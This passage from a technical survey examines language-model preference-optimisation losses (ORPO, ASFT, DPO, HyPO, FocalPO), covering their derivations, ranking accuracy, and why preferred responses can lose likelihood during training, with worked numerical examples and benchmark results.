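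Loosely, 1 − P can be read as the chance that the model picks a different token at any given step, which would be exact if every token in the response had the same probability P. ORPO's odds therefore reflect how much other tokens compete at each step of one response, and they carry no information about which other complete answers hold the rest of the probability. Estimating sums over other answers requires other methods, such as scoring answers borrowed from other prompts.

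Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, rewrite several preference losses as logical formulas. They express the core of ORPO as

log [ P_w (1 − P_l) / (P_l (1 − P_w)) ]

and treat 1 − P as the negation of a response, so that the fraction weighs "preferred and not rejected" against "rejected and not preferred". They set length normalisation aside as a separate choice. For comparing the logical form of losses this is reasonable, but in practice the choice decides whether the two negations have any effect.

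How far does the odds ratio then depart from a plain ratio of length-normalised likelihoods? Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, prove that

log odds ratio ≥ (log P_w − log P_l) / (1 − P_l)

and that the two sides are close when the gap is small. In the example they are 0.300 and 0.286. The proof assumes that the preferred response already has the higher length-normalised likelihood, but the inequality also holds when it doesn't, because log-odds are a convex function of log P. ORPO's odds-ratio term is thus close to SimPO's loss without the margin γ, and with a β that varies from pair to pair. Here that β is 1.43. It would be 1.11 for a rejected response with P_l = 0.1 and 10 for one with P_l = 0.9.

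The odds ratio depends a little on the level of the likelihoods, which DPO's ratio does not. Halving both P_w and P_l in the example leaves the normalised log ratio at 0.20 but lowers the log odds ratio from 0.30 to 0.24, which raises the loss. The odds-ratio term therefore favours keeping both likelihoods high when the preferred response is ahead, but only weakly, because the loss can rise only from 0.554 to 0.598 however far both likelihoods fall by the same factor. If the rejected response is ahead, a joint fall lowers the loss. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, count ORPO among the losses under which both log-likelihoods can rise or fall together. The SFT term does more than the odds-ratio term to keep the preferred response's likelihood up.

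### The pointwise loss inside ORPO

The odds-ratio term is pairwise, but it contains a pointwise loss. To see this, note that the sigmoid of a difference in log-odds equals the preferred response's odds divided by the sum of both odds. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by (1 − P_w)(1 − P_l) turns this into P_w(1 − P_l) / D, where

D = P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w)

Taking the negative logarithm gives the odds-ratio term as

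−log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log D

In the example, the three parts are 1.000, 0.358 and −0.804, which sum to 0.554. Gorbatovski et al. (2026) derive this identity in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* to compare ORPO with a method that keeps the first two parts but omits the correction, log D.

That method is aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed six months after ORPO. Its loss is

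L = −log P_w − λ [ log P_w + log(1 − P_l) ]

The bracket is the training objective for a classifier that labels the preferred response 1 and the rejected response 0, judging each separately. D is a weighted average of P_l and 1 − P_l, so it can't exceed 1. Log D is therefore never positive, and ASFT's loss is never lower than ORPO's.

The correction matters most for pairs the model has already separated. ASFT's bracket pulls log P_w up with a constant strength of 1, regardless of P_l. In ORPO's odds-ratio term, the strength is P_l / D, which is 0.67 in the example, 0.2 when P_w is 0.5 and P_l is 0.1, and close to zero once the rejected response is very unlikely. The log D in that term therefore cancels most of the pull from −log P_w once P_w is well above P_l.

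Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence is a flaw in every Bradley–Terry loss. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the slope for the rejected response is P_w / P_l times the slope for the preferred one. They conclude that once the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one, training lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's. In ASFT, each slope depends only on its own response's probability: −1 / P_w for the preferred response and 1 / (1 − P_l) for the rejected one.

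The independence is real, but the factor P_w / P_l appears only because the slopes are taken with respect to the likelihoods. DPO's update uses the gradients of the log-likelihoods, and with respect to the log-likelihoods the Bradley–Terry slopes are equal and opposite. Measured the same way, ASFT's push on the rejected response equals that response's odds. This is 0.43 in the example, but with whole-response likelihoods it would be e⁻¹²⁰, and ASFT would reduce to ordinary SFT. ASFT therefore needs length normalisation to have any effect on rejected responses. ORPO does not, because its odds-ratio term would still push the rejected response down whenever that response was more likely than the preferred one.

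Wang and colleagues tested ASFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, ASFT won 32.5% of comparisons, DPO 31.8%, ORPO 28.4% and the starting model 21.9%. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so ASFT's lead over DPO is three or four prompts. Its lead over ORPO is larger, and it also beat ORPO on word overlap with reference texts. Wang and colleagues report more errors on mathematical reasoning.

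### The case for odds in 2024

Hong and colleagues argued for the odds ratio because they thought a probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a single-stage method. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the log ratio of each pair with its log odds ratio. The log odds ratios were more spread out. They reasoned that a loss built on the probability ratio must therefore drive the two likelihoods further apart to reach the same value inside the sigmoid. In a single-stage method, the model hasn't yet adapted to the kind of text it is learning, and they thought that suppressing the tokens of rejected responses too strongly could make its output degenerate.

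The arithmetic supports Hong and colleagues when the likelihoods are high. If P_w is 0.5, a log probability ratio of 2 requires P_l to fall to 0.07, while a log odds ratio of 2 requires it to fall only to 0.12. If P_w is 0.1, the two targets are nearly equal, at 0.014 and 0.015. Part of the contrast also comes from scale. For two uniform random numbers, the standard deviation is 1.4 for the log probability ratio and 2.6 for the log odds ratio, so multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give the same spread. Hong and colleagues plotted the log probability ratio multiplied by 1.0 and by 0.2, and multiplying by 0.2 makes its distribution look much narrower than it needs to be.

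They also trained one model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, using the same settings. Under the probability ratio, the average log-likelihood per token of the rejected responses soon fell below −4, while under the odds ratio it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. This shows that the odds ratio lowered the likelihood of rejected responses more slowly at those settings, but a fair comparison would have tuned the scale of each ratio.

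The weight λ had at least as much influence on where the likelihoods went. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, at three values:

| λ | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More likely | No less likely |
| 0.5 | More likely | Less likely |
| 1.0 | Less likely | Less likely, by more |

The gradient explains the first row. For the pair in the worked example, at λ = 0.1, the pull on the preferred response is about 18 times as strong as the push on the rejected one, so training is mostly SFT and has much the same side effect as SFT in the pilot. At λ = 1.0 the pull is still nearly three times as strong. The preferred response's fall in likelihood in the last row is therefore odd, since both terms of the loss pull that response up. The fall must be a side effect of updates on other responses. It didn't happen to every model, though.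 When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF at λ = 1.0, the rejected responses became less likely and the preferred ones stayed about as likely as SFT alone had made them.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, Mistral did worse at λ = 1.0 than at 0.1 in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better in roleplay, the humanities and science subjects. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for the Mistral models they released, so ORPO's best-known results come from a setting at which the rejected responses did not become less likely.

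Those results were impressive for early 2024. On AlpacaEval 2, the two released ORPO models won 11.3% and 12.2% of comparisons. Zephyr-β, which started from the same Mistral model and went through SFT and DPO on more data, won 11.0%. The standard errors were about one percentage point, so this is a tie, but ORPO needed only one training stage and only UltraFeedback. Its margins over other baselines were wider but less informative. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT and DPO. For Llama 2, the team's own run of SFT and DPO produced text that could not be scored. These results suggest that the DPO runs had gone wrong in some way.

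More controlled comparisons used OPT models of three sizes, with a reward model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, ORPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback the figures were 49%, 51% and 58%. Hong and colleagues saw a trend in ORPO's favour as models grow, but the trend is based on only three small models.

### One stage or two?

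ORPO's single-stage design did less well in later tests. Zhao, Winata and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with each of several methods, on pairs they had chosen from the model's own answers. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.92% before training. DPO raised it to 37.95% and SimPO to 47.96%, but ORPO left it at 22.91%. In a separate test, they added an SFT term to a length-normalised version of DPO, and the win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9%. The drop was only about one point with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Still, both results suggest that ORPO's weakness may lie in its SFT term and not in the odds ratio.

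Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this directly by training the base Llama 3.1 8B model on UltraFeedback. The single-stage runs applied the full ORPO or ASFT loss to the base model. The other runs began with a separate epoch of SFT on the preferred responses, then applied the comparison loss with or without its SFT term. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and let the single-stage runs last up to two epochs so that the training budgets were similar.

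| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO as published | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| Base | ASFT as published | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |

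Separating the two stages raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO's 23.4% given standard errors of about 0.8 points. In the third row, a model that had already been through SFT gained nothing extra from ORPO as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss. The weak single-stage result therefore came from running SFT and the comparison at the same time, not from a missing SFT stage.

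Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected the SFT term to be redundant, since the identity shows that the odds-ratio term already contains −log P_w, but redundancy alone would not make the results worse. A likelier reason is the effect Hong and colleagues saw in their pilot, where SFT on preferred responses also raised the likelihood of rejected ones. An SFT term that stays active throughout training keeps counteracting the part of the loss that lowers that likelihood.

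The better recipe removes the only part of ORPO's loss that keeps raising the likelihood of the preferred response after a gap has opened between it and the rejected one. Win rates measure the text a model writes, so they don't show whether the preferred responses in the training data became less likely as a result.

The separate SFT stage requires little extra training. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it on fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations. With 5–10% of the data, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it. Two-stage ORPO still needs no reference model, so it keeps that advantage over DPO.

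Their other change was to multiply the log odds ratio inside the sigmoid by a constant β, whereas λ scales the whole term. With β below 1, the gap must grow wider before the weight on a pair fades. The best values for ORPO were below 1 in every set-up, such as 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Mistral. Compared with β = 1, tuning β raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. For a three-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. Unlike DPO's β, this β doesn't measure distance from a reference model, though it still affects how far training moves the model.

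Once both methods had a separate SFT stage and a tuned β, ORPO's odds ratio and DPO's ratio to a reference model gave similar results. With Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO won 20.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 19.0%, with margins of error of about two points. On summarisation, DPO was ahead, at 91.2% against 90.2%. With Qwen 2.5 14B, both methods averaged 32.8% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The choice between a pairwise loss and a pointwise one, such as ASFT, affected results more than the choice between the two scores.

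## Do trained models rank preferred responses above rejected ones?

DPO's loss measures how far the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses has moved from the reference model's gap. Training can lower the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected response remains more likely overall. On most of the datasets that researchers have checked, open models give the preferred response the higher likelihood in fewer than half of the pairs, and DPO barely changes that share.

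### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Suppose the reference model already favours the rejected response, and training with β = 0.1 moves the log-likelihoods as follows.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −110 | −100 | −10 |
| Log-likelihood, trained model | −107 | −102 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, and the preferred response now has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as correct when measuring reward accuracy. But the trained model is still about 148 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, so the pair lowers ranking accuracy.

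Benchmarks for reward models usually report reward accuracy, which gives DPO models higher scores than their likelihoods alone would. *RewardBench* (2024) scored ten DPO models with and without their reference models and found clearly lower accuracy without them. *RM-Bench* (2024) found the same for models trained from Tulu 2. Even reward accuracy can be poor on unfamiliar preferences. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO was higher for the right response in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a dedicated reward model of the same size.

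A chatbot does not use the reference model when it writes an answer. For that reason, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) considered ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, and they measured it widely in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

### The 2024 measurements

Chen and colleagues tested ten reference models, some only pretrained and some fine-tuned, and four models trained with DPO or RLHF. They drew 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The models' accuracy at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one was nearly always below 60%. On the test split of HH-RLHF, all 14 models scored between 45% and 47% with whole-response likelihoods and between 49% and 53% with length-normalised ones.

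The clear exception was a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, on which most models exceeded 90% accuracy after length normalisation. UltraFeedback was a harder test because models had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time, and no model did better. The best model, Zephyr-7B-DPO, reached 3.5%, even though its DPO training used UltraFeedback.

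Two of the models can be compared before and after DPO. On HH-RLHF, Zephyr's whole-response accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.5%, and Tulu 2's fell from 46.7% to 46.1%. With 1,000 examples, changes this small are noise.

Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their likelihood, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a model prefers bad answers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 46.0% on HH-RLHF, almost the same as Llama 2 Chat's 46.2%, which suggests that whole-response likelihood mostly reflected length. Normalising by length removes much of this effect, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample text from a length-normalised likelihood, so it is unclear what such a ranking means for the model's output.

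### How high could ranking accuracy be?

Even perfect training would not rank every pair correctly, because the objective also holds the model near its reference. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w. As in the earlier example of 100 raters, the average loss is lowest when the difference between the two implicit rewards is log(α / (1 − α)). That difference is also β times the change in the log-likelihood gap since the reference model. Setting the two equal, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the ideal likelihood ratio:

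p*(y_w | x) / p*(y_l | x) = [p_ref(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Perfectly optimised RLHF leads to the same formula if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.8, the second factor is 4¹⁰, so training should add 13.9 to the log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses. That would correct the ranking of the pair in the table, where the reference model favours the rejected response by 10. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 50, the ideal model would still favour it by 36.

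The formula requires knowing how raters split on each pair. Most datasets give only one label or the majority's choice, so Chen and colleagues used a validation set from AlpacaFarm in which four people judged each pair. The table shows the median of the ideal accuracies they computed for five values of β between 0.01 and 10.

| Model | Length-normalised | Median ideal | Whole response | Median ideal |
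|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

They call the shortfall, which runs from 19 to 59 percentage points, the alignment gap.

The measured accuracies are solid, but the ideal accuracies look too high. For unanimous pairs, Chen and colleagues replaced the zero share of dissenters with 0.001, so at β = 10 the formula can at most double the ratio of the preferred response's likelihood to the rejected one's. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly by whole-response likelihood, yet its lowest ideal accuracy across the five values of β is 90%. Both figures can be right only if the rejected response was more likely by less than a factor of two in almost half of all pairs, which is hard to believe of responses many tokens long.

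The length-normalised ideals have a different problem, which is that the formula describes whole responses but the calculation applies its full correction to the normalised ratio. If both responses have 100 tokens, multiplying the whole-response ratio by 1,000 raises the normalised ratio by only 7%. So the models do fall short of the objective's ideal, but probably by less than the table implies.

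### How far the loss must fall

The second theorem in the paper gives the loss at which a pair's ranking becomes correct. Let c be the reference model's error on the pair, its log-likelihood for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. Write g for the trained model's likelihood gap. The DPO loss for the pair is then

L = −log σ(β(g + c))

The ranking is correct when g is at least zero. The loss falls steadily as g rises, so this is the same as requiring

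L ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table gives the threshold for β = 0.1 and the pair's weight in DPO's gradient when the ranking flips. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

| c | Rejected response ahead at the start by a factor of | Loss needed | Weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A difference in length alone can produce an error of 50. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by about one nat, a preferred response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one has this error. By the time the ranking of such a pair flips, the pair's weight has dropped to about one seventy-fifth of its starting value.

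If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and the threshold is above 0.693. The pair's loss therefore starts below the threshold, and reducing it further keeps the ranking correct. The same average loss can thus occur with very different ranking accuracies, depending on the reference model.

IPO's loss is zero when the model improves on the reference gap by a fixed amount, which is 5 at β = 0.1, so a pair with c = 10 is still ranked wrongly at zero loss. ORPO has no reference model and hence no c. Its odds-ratio term drops below 0.693 only when the preferred response has the higher length-normalised likelihood.

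Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make a ranking virtually impossible for DPO to correct. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it gives the threshold but whether training reaches it is an empirical question. Because the best gap for a pair labelled once is infinite, a flexible enough model would eventually rank every such training pair correctly.

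### Few rankings flip before overfitting

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, each three times with different random seeds. They tracked 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly.

In one Pythia run, the loss fell throughout. But at the point of lowest validation loss, where a trainer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the reward margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Most of the pairs that checkpoint ranked correctly were ones its reference model had also ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the model had begun to overfit.

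The pairs with the largest reference errors were much longer than the easy pairs, which tended to have a preferred response that was clearly better. The paper acknowledges that all nine runs used the same dataset, so the 10% figure may not hold for other datasets, but the threshold does because it follows from the loss.

Besides a bad reference model, uneven numbers of comparisons can cause a wrong ranking when responses share parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response, the second, the highest probability, 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses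 and only five for each of the other pairs, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 0.21, because the frequent comparison raised θ. Responses in a language model also share parameters, but there are billions of them, so the conflict is unlikely to be this stark.

### Does ranking fixed pairs say anything about what a model writes?

A model may never generate either response in a given pair, so how it ranks them need not reflect how well it writes. Chen and colleagues say they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and that a strong classifier of preferences might still generate poor text. They study ranking accuracy because many preference-learning methods were designed to improve it and because, they argue, DPO optimises it directly. That last claim is too strong, since their proof assumes that the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise,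 DPO optimises the ranking of implicit rewards.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, provide the best evidence for the objection. They trained models with the IPO loss, some offline on a fixed set of response pairs and others online on pairs of their own responses, which a separate preference model labelled during training. They used a larger preference model in place of human judges throughout.

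The offline models classified 60–70% of the fixed pairs correctly. The online models stayed at about 50% or slightly below, yet they wrote better responses on all four datasets. Among the offline models, classification accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the writing. A pair counted as correct if the likelihood of the preferred response had risen relative to that of the rejected one since SFT, so these results concern reward accuracy. It would be surprising if plain ranking accuracy, which the training targets less directly, were a better guide to quality.

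Chen and colleagues looked for a connection between ranking accuracy and win rate in their own models. They had GPT-4 compare responses from successive checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B with those of the reference model, on 500 prompts from the training set. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

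They then multiplied the reference gap in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Factors of 1.25 or more keep the model closer to its reference, and at those values ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining. The pattern comes from one small model, but it suggests that raising ranking accuracy regardless of other effects would be a mistake.

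### Pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the rankings while keeping the reference model. It calls a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. On such pairs, DPO's gradient can fade while the ranking is still wrong, which the paper calls premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, β is 1, and the log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the trained model. The gradient's weight has already dropped to 0.119, although the trained model still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Without the reference model, the weight would be 0.731.

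A better reference model may not solve this. Yuan and colleagues measured the likelihoods that three versions of Llama-3-8B gave to the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback, and even the version trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher likelihood on about 45% of pairs. They used whole-response likelihoods, whereas SimPO trains length-normalised ones, so some of those pairs will be misranked only because the preferred response is longer.

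Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference gap in the loss with zero whenever it is negative. On all other pairs it is identical to DPO. They compared the two from the same SFT model with the same settings:

| Loss | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
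| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

HyPO improved both the ranking and the writing, but it still ranked about 40% of held-out pairs wrongly.

This explanation needs qualifying because the experiment set β to 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the example. At that setting, the example pair has a weight of about 0.50 under either loss. The two losses differ noticeably only when the reference model favors the rejected response by about 100 nats. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.73 under HyPO and 0.50 under DPO, and by the time the trained model's ranking flips, the weights are 0.50 and 0.27. Errors that large usually mean that the preferred response is much longer, so HyPO may work partly by encouraging longer answers. The raw win rate rose more than the length-corrected one, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

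*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight on wrongly ranked pairs because DPO rarely fixes them. On Llama-3-Instruct, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%, whereas putting extra weight on those pairs did worse than DPO. These results seem to conflict with HyPO's, but the two are compatible. FocalPO classifies a pair by its implicit rewards, so the pair in the first table, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, counts as correctly ranked. HyPO classifies the same pair as pessimistic, and both methods would give it more relative emphasis than DPO does.

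FocalPO and HyPO conflict over pairs where the model strongly favors the rejected response. FocalPO gives these pairs less weight, while HyPO trains harder on them if the reference model also favors the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the mistake when the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

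## Why does the preferred response often become less likely?

DPO's loss allows the preferred and rejected responses to lose probability together, and in practice they often do. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven papers on the problem. Its usual name, likelihood displacement, comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses when training has lowered the preference loss. The ranking can still be correct. In the low ending described earlier, the preferred response was still 20 times as likely as the rejected one.

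The drop in the preferred response's likelihood is odd because the loss gradient always includes a push towards that response. Something else in the update must outweigh that push, and researchers disagree about what it is.

### Updates spill over between responses

All of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes one response less likely also affects others. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step, the log-likelihoods change by about

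Δ log p(y_w | x) ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

Δ log p(y_l | x) ≈ C (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the step size times β times the pair's weight, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. The inner product g_w · g_l is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both lines, so neither likelihood moves independently of the other. In their analysis of margin-based losses, Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

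Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap changes by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The gap therefore grows whether the two likelihoods rise or fall. The table shows three cases, with C set to 1.

| Length of g_w | Length of g_l | Cosine of the angle | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
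| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The preferred response loses probability when the cosine between the two gradients exceeds ‖g_w‖ / ‖g_l‖. A cosine can't exceed 1, so this only happens when the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that it often does. One likely reason is that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so the rejected response's gradient tends to lengthen as training makes that response less likely.

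*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a change in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The likelihood of the preferred response rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. The quantity ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l went from positive to negative, as the formula requires.

The gradients of the preferred and rejected responses align partly because the responses share words. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is identical except that it begins with "Negative". Training raises the probability of the shared words after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". If the model gives those words a lower probability after "Negative", the downward push is stronger. Because the contexts are similar, much of the downward push carries over to the preferred response.

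Yuan and colleagues analyse this case in a simplified model in which the push carries over completely. If "Positive" and "Negative" start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a step of unit size raises the log-probability of "Positive" by 0.8. If each shared word has only one alternative, and has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.5 after "Negative", the same step lowers the log-probability of each shared word in the preferred response by 0.08. With more than ten such words, the whole preferred response becomes less likely, even though "Positive", the one word that matters, has become more likely.

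They tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the response was a single word, the correct label became more likely. When the same words followed the label in both responses, the correct response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the ending was longer. The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for single words and positive for the longer responses, and it increased with the number of shared words. Within a response, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" still pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for the shared words were nearly parallel in some positions.

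These formulas apply to any pairwise loss, with different multipliers on the two gradients. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) extends them from single steps to continuous training and calls the inner-product term a coupling drag. An SFT term counteracts the drag by adding a further multiple of ‖g_w‖². *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall was largely absent when training with a length-normalised DPO loss that included an SFT term, but it did not test the same loss without that term.

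The formulas give the condition under which the preferred response becomes less likely, but they don't explain why a model's gradients meet that condition when the two responses share no words.

### A single token can lose probability too

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a list of output weights W_z of the same length, and the token's score is the inner product W_z · h.

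Their theorem covers training on one prompt with one-token responses, and treats both h and the output weights as freely adjustable. At any moment, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at a rate that is lower (and possibly negative) the larger this sum is:

W_w · W_l + Σ p(z | x) W_z · (W_w − W_l)

W_w and W_l are the output weights of the preferred and rejected tokens, and the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. The second is large when likely tokens lie in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The other terms in the full formula are never negative and raise the preferred token's probability, so a large total from these two terms makes a fall possible but doesn't guarantee it. A second theorem shows that log-probability grows fastest for the tokens with the largest W_z · (W_w − W_l).

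For example, suppose "No" is the preferred response, "Never" is the rejected one, and training can change only one coordinate of the hidden embedding. On that coordinate, the output weights of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 1, 2 and −1. The other coordinates account for the starting probabilities. Since 1 − 2 is negative, training lowers the coordinate. A shift of −2 changes the three scores by −2, −4 and +2.

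| | No | Never | Yes | No / Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Hidden embedding shifts by −2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 63 |
| Only the output weights change | 0.96 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 63 |

"Never" is a stronger negation than "No", so raising "No" relative to "Never" shifts the model's output away from negation, and "No" loses most of its probability to "Yes". The last row reaches the same ratio by changing the output weights of "No" and "Never" so that the score of "No" rises by 1 and the score of "Never" falls by 1. DPO's loss is the same in both rows.

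The fall is also easy to miss at first. Shifting the coordinate raises or lowers a token's probability depending on how the token's weight compares with the average weight under the model's current probabilities. At the start, that average is exactly 1, the same as the weight of "No", so a tiny step leaves the probability of "No" unchanged. As "Yes" gains probability, the average drops below 1 and "No" becomes less likely.

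Razin and colleagues prove that the last row is typical. If the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the output weights are trained, the probability of a single-token preferred response never falls. Displacement in the one-token case therefore requires the hidden embedding to change. Yuan and colleagues reached a compatible result, also with fixed hidden states, for a model that initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens.

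### What the one-prompt experiments rule out

Real models behave like the example. Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with, and assigned each prompt a preferred and a rejected one-word answer. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows averages over ten runs, each on a different prompt.

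| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.59 |

When "Yes" was preferred and "No" was rejected, the words that increased most in likelihood were variants of "Yes", such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space before it. When the preferred and rejected answers meant roughly the same thing, words with the opposite meaning also became more likely. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

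These figures are the largest drops at any point in training, so the final drops may be smaller. They are still far too large to be noise, and they show that several causes proposed earlier are not necessary. Other researchers had attributed the drop to models too small to fit the data, many training examples, or responses of more than one token. Here a model with eight billion parameters was trained on one example with one-token answers, and the probability of the preferred answer fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The SFT stage before DPO isn't necessary either, because Razin and colleagues found similar drops in base models that had skipped it. They also found similar drops with IPO.

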